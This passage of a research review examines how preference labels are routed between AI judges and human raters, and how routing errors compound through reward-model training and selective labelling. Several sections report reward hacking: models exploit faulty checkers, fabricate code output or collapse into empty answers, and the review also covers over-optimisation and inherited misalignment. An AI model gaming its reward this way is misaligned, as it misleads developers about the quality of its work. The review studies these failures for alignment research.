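By the fifth round, humans had labelled 20% of the working data. If half of those labels corrected an error, the working data became 10 points more accurate. But without back-off and amplification, the reward model improved by only about 1 point. A developer who had measured only label accuracy would have expected a much larger improvement. The ablation switched off both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. In a separate test with back-off on, making no extra copies gave smaller early gains, and making eight copies also did worse than making a moderate number.

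### Accuracy and win rates

With GPT-4o as the judge, RLTHF raised label accuracy on HH-RLHF from 74.7% to 89.6% using human labels on 6% of the full dataset, and on TL;DR from 78.8% to 88.0% using 7%. Correcting 6% of a dataset's labels one at a time can raise its accuracy by at most 6 points. The 14.9-point gain on HH-RLHF exceeded this because the reward model applied what it learned from the corrections to comparisons that no human had labelled. The choice of comparisons also mattered, as RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

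The team then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how often the result beat the same model before preference training:

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
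| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On HH-RLHF, training on the AI labels alone brought no improvement. RLTHF beat even the all-human labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points. With about 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. These two leads are therefore close to what chance could produce. RLTHF's lead over the AI-only labels on HH-RLHF is much larger.

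### A reward model corrected the answer key

The "human" labels in these experiments come from the two public datasets, with a correction described in the appendix. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label that conflicted with the model's predictions, which was 25% of them on HH-RLHF and 20% on TL;DR. The corrected labels served as the ground truth in every experiment. RLTHF's simulated human supplies these same labels, and the "all human" row above also uses them.

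The simulated human is therefore always right. The answer key also suits the method unusually well, because filtering with a reward model has already removed the labels that are hard for such a model to fit.

By this key, the original raters were right on about 75% of HH-RLHF comparisons and 80% of TL;DR comparisons, barely more than GPT-4o's 74.7% and 78.8%. A developer who hired similar raters would start with $h$ and $m$ almost equal on average. Any gain would depend on the raters doing better than the AI on the comparisons that RLTHF selects, and the experiment can't show whether they would.

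The team also tested the correction by training models on the corrected labels. These models had a win rate of 55.7% on HH-RLHF, against 51.0% for models trained on the original labels, and 60.2% against 59.4% on TL;DR. This suggests that flipping labels removed more errors than it introduced, at least according to the AI that judged the answers. On questions of value, though, a reward model can't distinguish a careless label from a sincere minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels express no real preference, because people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked.

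The team also expects people to make fewer mistakes when they have less to label. This is plausible, since the money for one human label on every comparison would pay for about 16 labels on each comparison in the selected 6%. The results are best read as showing what very careful human labels could achieve.

### Using stronger models to find confident mistakes

A router can also look for consistent errors by comparing the AI judge with other models. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied preferences that differ from person to person. Their AI judge is Qwen3-4B, the same model that they go on to train. It predicts which answer a person with a given profile would prefer, and three larger models make the same prediction. If the judge gives answer A a probability of $p$ and the larger models give it $q$ on average, the score for requesting a human label is

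$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

This score is the judge's expected squared error if the larger models' average is correct. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.9. The score is 0.65 if the larger models average 0.2, and 0.09 if they also average 0.9. A threshold on the judge's own confidence would treat the two cases alike. The score still misses errors that all four models share.

The full method also gives priority to people whose preferences the AI predicts badly, and to a group that the developer can choose. The experiments measured how well the trained model predicted people's preferences. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the full method recovered 75–86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on correct labels. Selecting by the judge's uncertainty recovered 40–49%. The whole gap was probably only 1 to 2 points, since a lead over the best rival method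 of about 25 percentage points in the share recovered corresponded to 0.3–0.5 points of the underlying score.

As in RLTHF, Ding and colleagues took the human labels from a dataset, here a synthetic one, and treated them as correct. They also asked 13 people to rank answers from the trained models without telling them which model produced each answer. The model trained on 20% human labels had about the same average rank as the model trained only on human labels (2.30 against 2.31, where 1 is best), but the latter came first more often, in 38% of cases against 27%.

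### Asking a stronger judge during training

RLTHF collects its labels before training the supervised model, while *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* routes comparisons during training. Xu and colleagues use a small reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B for most comparisons and send the rest to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

Their router separates two reasons for doubt. A reward model may give two answers similar scores because they are about equally good, and then asking a stronger judge gains little. It may also be unsure because the comparison is unlike anything in its training data, which is where a stronger judge can help. The router therefore ignores how close the scores are and measures unfamiliarity:

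$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers representing the comparison, $\lambda$ is a scaling constant, and $\Sigma$ is large in directions that the training data cover poorly. The judge receives every comparison whose $u$ exceeds a threshold.

On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice small errors despite differences in style, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the 44% most unfamiliar comparisons to the judge raised this to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the same number were chosen at random. On the safety questions of another benchmark, however, at the largest number of comparisons sent to the judge, random selection was more accurate, with 91.6% compared with 90.0%.

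The effect on the trained model was much smaller. The supervised model was also Llama 3.1 8B, and the table shows its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests:

| Share sent to the judge | Most unfamiliar | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Sending a random 6.5% of examples to the judge appeared to lower the model's score by 1.6 points. The judge is more accurate than the reward model, so this loss is probably noise, and the gains from routing may be too, since they are about the same size. The consistency of the results is more persuasive, since routing by unfamiliarity beat random routing at every budget, both here and on AlpacaEval.

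### Choosing among reward models

In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) route each comparison to one of four small reward models. They first train a router on 50,402 human-labelled comparisons, using cases where one reward model was right and another wrong. The router keeps updating during DPO training. It randomly draws one set of weights for each reward model from a range of plausible values, then picks the reward model whose weights give the highest score. With this method, called Thompson sampling, the router keeps trying reward models whose quality is still uncertain.

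The Llama 3 model trained this way did better than models trained with any single reward model. It beat its starting version in 63.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons. That figure was 61.9% with the best single reward model and 58.4% with random routing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 75.7%, compared with 74.5% for the best single reward model.

The router's own accuracy is more informative. On comparisons from the same source as its training data, the initial router picked a reward model that gave the correct label 90.3% of the time, while the best single reward model was correct 81.4% of the time. On a different benchmark, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%, so the router's lead almost disappeared. These tests left out comparisons that all four reward models got wrong, so perfect routing would have scored 100%.

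Online updating is meant to repair this loss. When Wu and Lu tested it by replaying 2,939 human-labelled comparisons, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.2%, or about nine more correct comparisons.

The feedback signal may limit how much updating helps. The router gets no information about whether a label was correct, so it uses the supervised model's DPO loss on that label and counts a low loss as success. The loss is low when the supervised model already favours the answer marked as better. Suppose it favours the warm, wrong answer about the Moon by 1 unit on the scale that DPO uses. The loss is then 0.31 if the reward model also prefers the warm answer, and 1.31 if it prefers the correct one. Over many such cases, the router would learn to choose reward models that share the supervised model's mistakes.

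### Putting a person in place of the stronger judge

Some of this also applies to human labels. A developer can measure how unfamiliar a comparison is before asking either a person or a stronger AI to label it. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain comparisons to human annotators. These human labels would extend the reward model's training data to the kinds of answers the supervised model now writes.

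Humans, however, would have to label in batches between rounds, as in RLTHF, because a training run can't pause for each answer. At the largest budget, the judge answered 21,363 requests during training, which would take humans about 855 hours at 25 an hour. Labels collected in batches would always describe a slightly older version of the supervised model.

The bigger difference is that DeepSeek-R1 was much more accurate than the reward model on hard questions and about as accurate on easy ones, so the router only had to find the questions the reward model was likely to get wrong. Human raters may be no better than the AI on such questions, as the experiments with human raters showed, so a router that chooses between humans and AI also needs an estimate of $p_H(x)$.

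### A production router with limited human data

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router built at the online furniture retailer Wayfair for checking whether a product photograph meets 11 rules for serving as the main image. The router can choose Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reasoning off, the same model with reasoning on, or a person. A small network predicts the chance that each version of the model is right and the chance that both are wrong. The router sends cases to a person when both versions are likely to be wrong.

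| Method | Accuracy | Sent to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning always on | 69.3% | none |
| Threshold on the models' confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| The new router | 82.8% | 21.7% |

The study counts every human label as correct. On that assumption, sending a random 21.7% of examples to humans and the rest to the reasoning model would give 76.0% accuracy, so good selection added about 7 points. A simple confidence threshold was nearly as accurate as the new router, whose 0.8-point lead could come entirely from its extra human reviews. The router had a clearer advantage in reasoning tokens, saving 66% of them, against 55% for the threshold.

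Both versions of the model failed on about half of the examples that went to humans, and human work is most valuable on those shared failures. But they occurred only on subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus of the picture. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can disagree on such rules, so the assumption that reviewers are always right is least realistic on the rules where the router uses them most.

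The team calls this a "cold start", meaning a new task with few labels, but it had 9,358 labelled examples and trained the router on 6,550 of them. Labelling all 9,358 at 25 an hour would take about 374 hours. Wayfair needed these labels anyway to approve the launch, and the team doesn't claim that its router needs fewer labels than other methods. The team plans to use the human labels to improve the system, but did not test a model trained on them.

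### What developers have published

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a developer's own pipeline. The Chinese company Skywork selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million to train its second generation of reward models. Human raters carefully checked a small set. For each of these that the current reward model got wrong, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar unchecked comparisons. A group of AI judges then labelled the retrieved comparisons, with human-labelled examples in their prompts. After this stage, the pipeline kept existing labels that the reward model agreed with and sent the other comparisons to the AI judges.

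The reward model's mistakes thus lead to more AI labels, whereas in RLTHF signs of a wrong label lead to human labels. In a test of the first round, however, human filtering of new data improved the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering with AI judges alone. In another test, raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while raters who also had written guidelines, search engines and other AI models added 3.2. Much of the human contribution therefore came from guidelines and tools that crowd workers rarely have.

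Much less is public about the frontier laboratories. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that there is "no documented case" of these laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Scalable oversight means making limited human supervision go further, so the statement would cover routing. But the remark is brief, the paper is about whether researchers understand AI-written work, and laboratories may use methods they don't publish. RLTHF came mostly from Microsoft researchers and the fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, but neither paper shows that the company involved trains its products this way.

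### Supervised models stronger than both supervisors

None of these experiments trains a model that is better than both the AI judge and the humans. In RLTHF, GPT-4o supervises a 3-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-R1 is far stronger than the Llama model it helps to train. Ding and colleagues come closer, because their AI judge starts out as the supervised model, but their human labels are correct by definition. Wu and Lu use four reward models, three of them smaller than the model they train, but their router learned from human labels that the study treated as correct.

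If the supervised model were stronger, humans could mislabel the comparisons that the router sends them. RLTHF would then put four copies of each mistake into the training set, and the reward model would make similar mistakes on other comparisons. Win rates, the usual score for the trained model, would also become less reliable, because the AI judge may be unable to recognise the better answer.

A developer could study part of this problem now by adding training to the earlier rehearsal with hidden answers. A strong model would train on difficult mathematics, using labels routed between a weak AI judge and lay raters. The developer would then use the hidden answers to check whether these labels made the model better or taught it the supervisors' mistakes.

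## How routing errors compound

When a comparison is routed to the wrong judge, its label is somewhat more likely to be wrong. The later harm depends on how that label affects training. No published experiment has followed a routed pipeline through several rounds of training, so any estimate of this harm has to combine studies of separate steps.

### A small error rate in the wrong place

This example uses different invented numbers from the earlier one. Suppose 10% of comparisons are hard. The AI judge is right on 95% of the easy comparisons and 60% of the hard ones, while humans are right on 75% of the hard ones. A perfect router sends exactly the hard comparisons to humans, which leaves 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 25%, or 7.0%, of the labels wrong. If the AI judge is confident on half of the hard comparisons and the router therefore keeps the AI's labels for them, the share of wrong labels rises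 to 7.75%.

A developer could easily overlook a rise of 0.75 points. But the missed comparisons, which are 5% of the data, now hold 26% of all the wrong labels. If training then pushes the supervised model towards harder outputs, and hard comparisons grow to 30% of the data, the picture changes as follows:

| | Hard share 10% | Hard share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, AI judge alone | 8.5% | 15.5% |
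| Wrong labels, perfect router | 7.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong labels, router that misses half the hard comparisons | 7.75% | 13.25% |
| Share of that router's wrong labels in the missed comparisons | 26% | 45% |

Most of the rise in the error rate from 7.75% to 13.25% would also happen with a perfect router, because both supervisors do worse on hard comparisons. Misrouting adds 0.75 points to the error rate at first and 2.25 points later.

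The table assumes that the router keeps missing half of the hard comparisons. If the AI judge is confident on most of the new hard comparisons, the router might miss 80% of all hard comparisons. In that case, 14.6% of labels would be wrong, and the missed comparisons would account for 66% of the wrong labels.

### Concentrated errors teach a rule

Suppose wrong labels fall at random on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of comparisons, each of which has a clearly better answer. Under the reward-model formula given at the start, the best fit to these labels is

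$$r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse}) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The gap is 2.48 at an error rate of 7.75% and 0.41 at 40%, the error rate for the missed comparisons. The smaller gap is still positive, so with enough data the reward model ranks the better answer higher even on those comparisons. It learns the reverse ranking only where more than half of the labels are wrong.

Random errors stay below that limit, but errors that follow a pattern may not. Two AI judges might both be right on 60% of the missed comparisons, with the first making its mistakes at random and the second always picking the warmer answer, which is the better one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of the first judge's labels ranks every pair correctly. A reward model trained on the second judge's labels can predict them perfectly by scoring warmth, and it is then wrong on 40% of new comparisons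 of this kind.

Large amounts of random noise do seem to be tolerable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons, of which 33.6% had the wrong label. As the amount of data grew, the trend had the same shape as with clean labels, although the theory predicts that it takes more comparisons for the trend to appear when labels are noisy. The study drew its labels from the formula above, so errors were more common on close pairs, but the correct label was always at least as likely as the wrong one.

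The effect of a similar number of errors can depend heavily on which examples contain them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the HH-RLHF preference data and flipped 30% of the labels. Flipping the pairs with the clearest difference in score left the learned signal largely intact, while flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. With the closest pairs flipped, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, close to the 44% that resulted from flipping half of all labels at random.

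This supports only part of the account. Flipping labels on hard pairs did the most damage, and the comparisons a router misses are hard ones. But an AI judge's confident mistake may look more like a clear pair than a close one, and flipping labels on clear pairs did much less harm. Wu also reversed every label in the chosen group, while in the worked example 40% of the missed labels are wrong.

Random label flips did damage that was barely visible in ordinary accuracy checks. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but flipping about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for better and worse answers. As the labels got worse, the correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model that can't learn quality from its labels may rely on a surface feature instead.

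Surface features cause problems in real preference data too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as padding and flattery had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a rule favouring longer answers reproduces about 57% of human labels in two large datasets, and that reinforcement learning strongly amplifies such a slight skew. Two methods of correcting for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people want the longer answer.

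*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks average out much random noise but absorb errors that point in one direction. But in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the ratings hardly affected the reward model, probably because a shift across all ratings mostly preserves the order of answers, whereas a preference for warmth changes it.

Software that filters out wrong labels may also fail when the errors follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a leading filter on simulated robots. In most settings with patterned errors, methods without a filter learned better than the filtered one. But some patterned errors, such as mistakes on pairs of movements with very different joint forces, were easier to detect than random errors.

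Nobody has compared a reward model trained on a router's errors with one trained on the same number of random errors. The studies above measure the effect of patterned errors, but it is still unknown how strongly a router's remaining errors follow a pattern.

### Optimisation finds confident mistakes

A flaw that is rare before training can become common once training rewards it. Suppose 1% of the supervised model's answers contain a flaw, and the reward model scores those answers above all others. A developer who draws 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets a flawed answer 47% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calls this process amplification. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it changes the model itself, so the flaw becomes part of how it normally answers.

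This result is known as reward over-optimisation. The score that training maximises keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls and then falls. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that the gap between the score and true quality grows predictably with the strength of optimisation.

A router can affect which flaws the model learns in training. If a flaw makes the AI judge unsure, the router sends the answer to a person, who may mark it down. If the judge confidently approves a flawed answer, no person sees it and the answer keeps its reward. Training then suppresses flaws that make the judge unsure and reinforces those it confidently approves. The same could happen when the router sends uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge instead of a person, as the router of Xu and colleagues does.

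The clearest evidence on which errors training exploits comes from a controlled experiment with no router. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small language models on long sums of decimals, with rewards from a program that checked the answers. The models began at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a correct checker. The researchers then planted one type of error at a time:

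| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

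The models did not just add the rewarded word to a normal answer. Under the "python" error, they wrote code and then made up its output. Under "Certainly", they mostly went on reasoning correctly. To capture the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ measures how much better answer $y$ is than the model's other answers to the same question, according to a correct checker. Common triggers led to collapse if their value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value usually died out before the model could learn to exploit them.

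The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one test, the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer. In another, it accepted them on only one side. It made fewer mistakes at first in the second test, but the model ended up worse. For a routing developer, a low rate of wrong labels before training is therefore weak evidence of safety. However, the sums are a very simple task, and real judges have many overlapping weaknesses.

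Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and found the same pattern with natural errors. One AI judge wrongly approved certain opening phrases, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Another judge sometimes approved empty answers, and 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. A person would catch an empty answer immediately, but would see it only if the router sent it to them.

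Not every weakness leads to this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the trained model exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never found the other two. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about noisy rewards, but its controlled tests redraw the errors each time a prompt appears, so they don't cover the persistent blind spots that matter here.

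Answers can get worse even without any training. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the constraints the answers had to meet. On instruction following, the answers got worse with every round.

A weaker AI judge may catch more of a frontier judge's confident mistakes than a second frontier judge would. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, but only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one.

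None of these experiments had people in the training loop. The claim that routing shifts a model from flaws the AI judge is unsure about toward flaws it confidently approves is therefore an inference from two separate findings. Training exploits whatever a judge approves, and routers that use a confidence threshold accept the judge's confident labels.

### The router never sees its own confident mistakes

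A bank that lends only to applicants it trusts never learns whether the others would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers have known it as verification bias since at least 1983. It arises in medicine because doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that evaluating a medical model only on tested patients can substantially bias estimates of its performance.

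A router that accepts confident AI labels creates the same problem. Let $p(x)$ be how often an example of kind $x$ occurs and $e(x)$ the chance that it gets a human label. The examples available for refitting the router follow

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \propto p(x)\,e(x)$$

With a strict confidence threshold, $e(x)$ is zero for every confident example. If the AI judge is confidently wrong about a topic, the router accepts its labels and no human labels those examples. The developer then refits the router on data that contain nothing from that topic, so nothing corrects the router's estimate and it makes the same mistake in the next round. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses this loop for a gate that decides which actions an AI system tries. It notes that adding randomness only among the cases that pass the gate doesn't help, because rejected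 cases still have no chance of selection.

The worked example shows how far off a developer's estimate of label accuracy can be if the developer assumes that every label the router accepts is for an easy comparison and is therefore 95% accurate.

| | Sent to humans | Estimated wrong labels | Actual wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard share 10%, half missed | 5% | 6.0% | 7.75% |
| Hard share 30%, half missed | 15% | 8.0% | 13.25% |
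| Hard share 30%, 80% missed | 6% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

In the second row, the router sends three times as many comparisons to humans, which at least warns the developer. In the third row, human work and estimated errors are almost unchanged, although the actual error rate has nearly doubled.

Refitting on selected data can also push a system to an extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a one-parameter example in which a model has outcome data only for cases it accepted. The loss on those cases keeps falling as the parameter rises to the largest value allowed, which may be a bad choice for the whole population.

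*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions to correct for selection. The recorded data must account for which cases have labels, and every kind of case must have had some chance of getting one. Human decision-makers often violate the first condition; a courtroom judge, for example, may notice things that aren't in the file. A router usually satisfies that condition because it decides from inputs the developer has stored. But a strict threshold violates the second condition, and reweighting can't make up for kinds of examples that have no human labels.

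Human labels on a few randomly chosen accepted examples would break the loop. Even without them, the loop may break if the AI judge's confident mistakes resemble its hesitant ones, because the router could then learn about the confident mistakes from human labels on the hesitant ones. Studies of lending and medicine establish the selection problem, but no experiment has measured how it develops when a preference router is repeatedly refit.

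### A retrained judge inherits its own labels

Developers may also use the routed dataset to train the next AI judge. In the worked example, the current judge supplies 95% of the labels in that dataset. The new judge can improve on the comparisons that went to humans, because people are right 75% of the time and the current judge 60%. But it trains on the current judge's answers for the missed comparisons. It may well become more confident in those answers, and a router with the same threshold would then miss more comparisons.

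Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, provide a theory of which errors a student inherits. It covers linear models and squared error, so it is only a guide to language models. They split a supervisor's error into a part that the student is able to reproduce, $I$, and a part that it is not, $F$. Let $A$ be the error that the student would still make with perfect labels. For the simplest kind of student in the theory,

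$$\text{supervisor's error} = I + F, \qquad \text{student's error} = I + A$$

The student beats its supervisor when $F$ is greater than $A$. A supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be. In one example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

In this theory, a judge retrained on its own labels gains nothing from them, because it can reproduce them exactly and so learns only to repeat them. Any improvement has to come from the human labels.

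The closest experiment is in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026), which trained a Qwen mathematics model on 12,769 problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. It scored 9.0 points lower on the MATH-500 test than the same model trained on correct answers. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, the gap was about 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop" in which the model easily earns rewards for answers it already tends to give. Methods designed to correct for noise did no better than the standard algorithm.

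Zhu and Kang found that replacing the answers with random numbers did more harm than patterned errors, lowering accuracy below that of the untrained model. But a random answer key is wrong on nearly every question, while the random flips discussed above affect a minority of labels.

They also tested human errors. In a sample of 600 database questions written for training, 62% of the official answers had mistakes. Models trained on the original answers scored 5 to 12 points lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Models can therefore inherit errors from human labels too. In *Confirmation bias*, participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues add that wrong human labels in RLTHF are more likely to carry over into later rounds, because the method asks people about the hardest comparisons.

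Some training methods use no outside labels and reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising. A routed pipeline should do better because it has human labels on part of its data, but the comparisons without human labels face much the same risk.

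Deleting suspicious examples may not remove an inherited trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied two unwanted behaviours that a version of Gemini had picked up from the model that wrote its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Both studies trained models on whole texts. A preference label carries far less information, so traits may pass through it less easily.

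### When students outgrow their supervisors

Student models do not always inherit their supervisors' errors. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the student recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two, although it was trained only to match the weak labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

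Goel and colleagues illustrate the puzzle with a student that is right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and ends up right 75% of the time. This is possible if the two models have learned different things. The teacher's labels show the student what the task is, and the student fills in the rest from what it has already learned. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove versions of this for simple models. In one, the student learns easy features from the teacher and relies on its earlier training for harder ones. In another, the student's training penalises complicated solutions more heavily than the teacher's did, which reduces mistakes the teacher learned from noise.

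To outperform its teacher, the student must avoid learning the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one line of theory in which the strong model does better because it can't fit those mistakes. Other theories rely on stopping training early. A stronger student has more knowledge to fill gaps with, but it can also fit more complicated mistakes, so greater strength could help or hurt. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points out that students avoid only some of their teachers' errors, and that they tend to learn simple patterns such as flattery because these explain many labels at once.

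These results are reassuring about training a model to predict labels. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where the model searches for answers that score highly. A reward model could be more accurate than its supervisors on ordinary answers and still have a rare flaw for the supervised model to find.

AI systems may also get better at designing such training. Claw Times reports that in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine Claude agents working on weak-to-strong supervision recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. Researchers can measure that gap only on tasks with known answers.

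### When repeated correction shrinks errors

Correction over several rounds can also reverse the growth. Suppose training multiplies the share of missed hard comparisons by $g$ in each round, and correction then removes a fraction $c$ of them. If $m_n$ is the share after round $n$,

$$m_{n+1} = g\,(1-c)\,m_n$$

The share shrinks when $c$ exceeds $1 - 1/g$. In the worked example, hard comparisons tripled, so $g = 3$ and correction must remove more than two thirds of the missed ones in each round. If it removes half, the share grows from 5% to 7.5% and then to 11.25%. If it removes 80%, the share falls to 3% and then to 1.8%. Nobody has measured $g$ or $c$ in a real routed pipeline, and both would probably change from round to round. If a router relies only on the AI judge's confidence, $c$ may be close to zero for confident mistakes.

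*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that errors shrank when the reward model was retrained each round. Over-optimisation declined as the reward model became more accurate, though the gains levelled off after three rounds. But the labels came from a model whose scores were treated as correct. In the example, humans are wrong on a quarter of hard comparisons, so repeated correction would have less effect.

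Some errors need more frequent correction than others. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a correct one. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the correct checker once every ten steps was mostly enough to restore learning. For an error that had caused collapse, this only slowed the decline, and preventing it took a correct check every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the pattern that the faulty checker wrongly accepted, combined with correct reasoning. If a developer stopped the correct checks, the model could still exploit the faulty one.

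It also matters which examples the developer corrects. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a model that learned from its own majority votes. Getting correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. Targeting works only if some signal points to the errors. Even then, the corrections may do little if the remaining errors outweigh them in training, as in RLTHF's ablation.

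A developer cannot tell from unlabelled data which of these outcomes to expect. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the unknown truth differs. In one case, the student's squared error is 3 lower than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Agreement between supervisors is the same in both cases, so the developer needs some correct labels to tell them apart. The number required can be modest, because in Li and Cai's theory it depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the student's size.

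## Auditing a routed dataset

If a router accepts every confident AI label, the developer gets no evidence about the AI judge's confident mistakes. To get that evidence, the developer draws an audit sample at random, regardless of how the examples were routed, and has a person check the labels.

A small audit of the accepted labels catches a large deterioration but not a slight one. In the last section's worked example, the router sends 5,000 hard comparisons out of 100,000 to humans and accepts the AI judge's labels on the other 95,000, which include 5,000 hard comparisons that it missed. The developer assumes that 5% of the accepted labels are wrong, but the true figure is 6.8%. Checking 200 accepted labels at random would turn up about 14 errors instead of the expected 10, a difference that could easily be chance. If the hard share grew to 30% of all comparisons and the router missed 80%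 of the hard ones, 13.9% of the accepted labels would be wrong. The same audit would then turn up about 28 errors, which is hard to miss.

The checkers should work without seeing the AI judge's verdict, since raters who see it tend to repeat the judge's mistakes. For now, we assume the checkers are always right.

### Weighting by the chance of a check

A developer may want to check some labels more often than others. Suppose the audit covers 20% of the human labels and 1% of the accepted AI labels:

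| | Labels | Checks | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 5,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 5 | 1,250 |
| Accepted AI labels | 95,000 | 950 | 65 | 100 | 6,500 |

The raw error rate among the checked labels is 16%, about twice the true rate, because the audit contains too many hard comparisons. To correct this, the developer divides each error by the probability $\pi_i$ that its example would enter the audit:

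$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,E_i$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if someone checked example $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 if its label is wrong. An error with a 1% chance of being checked counts as 100 errors if it is checked, so on average it counts once. The estimate is 7,750 errors in 100,000 labels, or 7.75%, which is correct.

The formula works only if every example has some chance of being checked. If no accepted labels were checked, it would give 1.25%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a correction of this kind that stays valid however biased the AI labels are, provided the sampling probabilities are known and bounded away from zero. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) adds that bad confidence scores don't bias the estimate either, though they can make it less precise.

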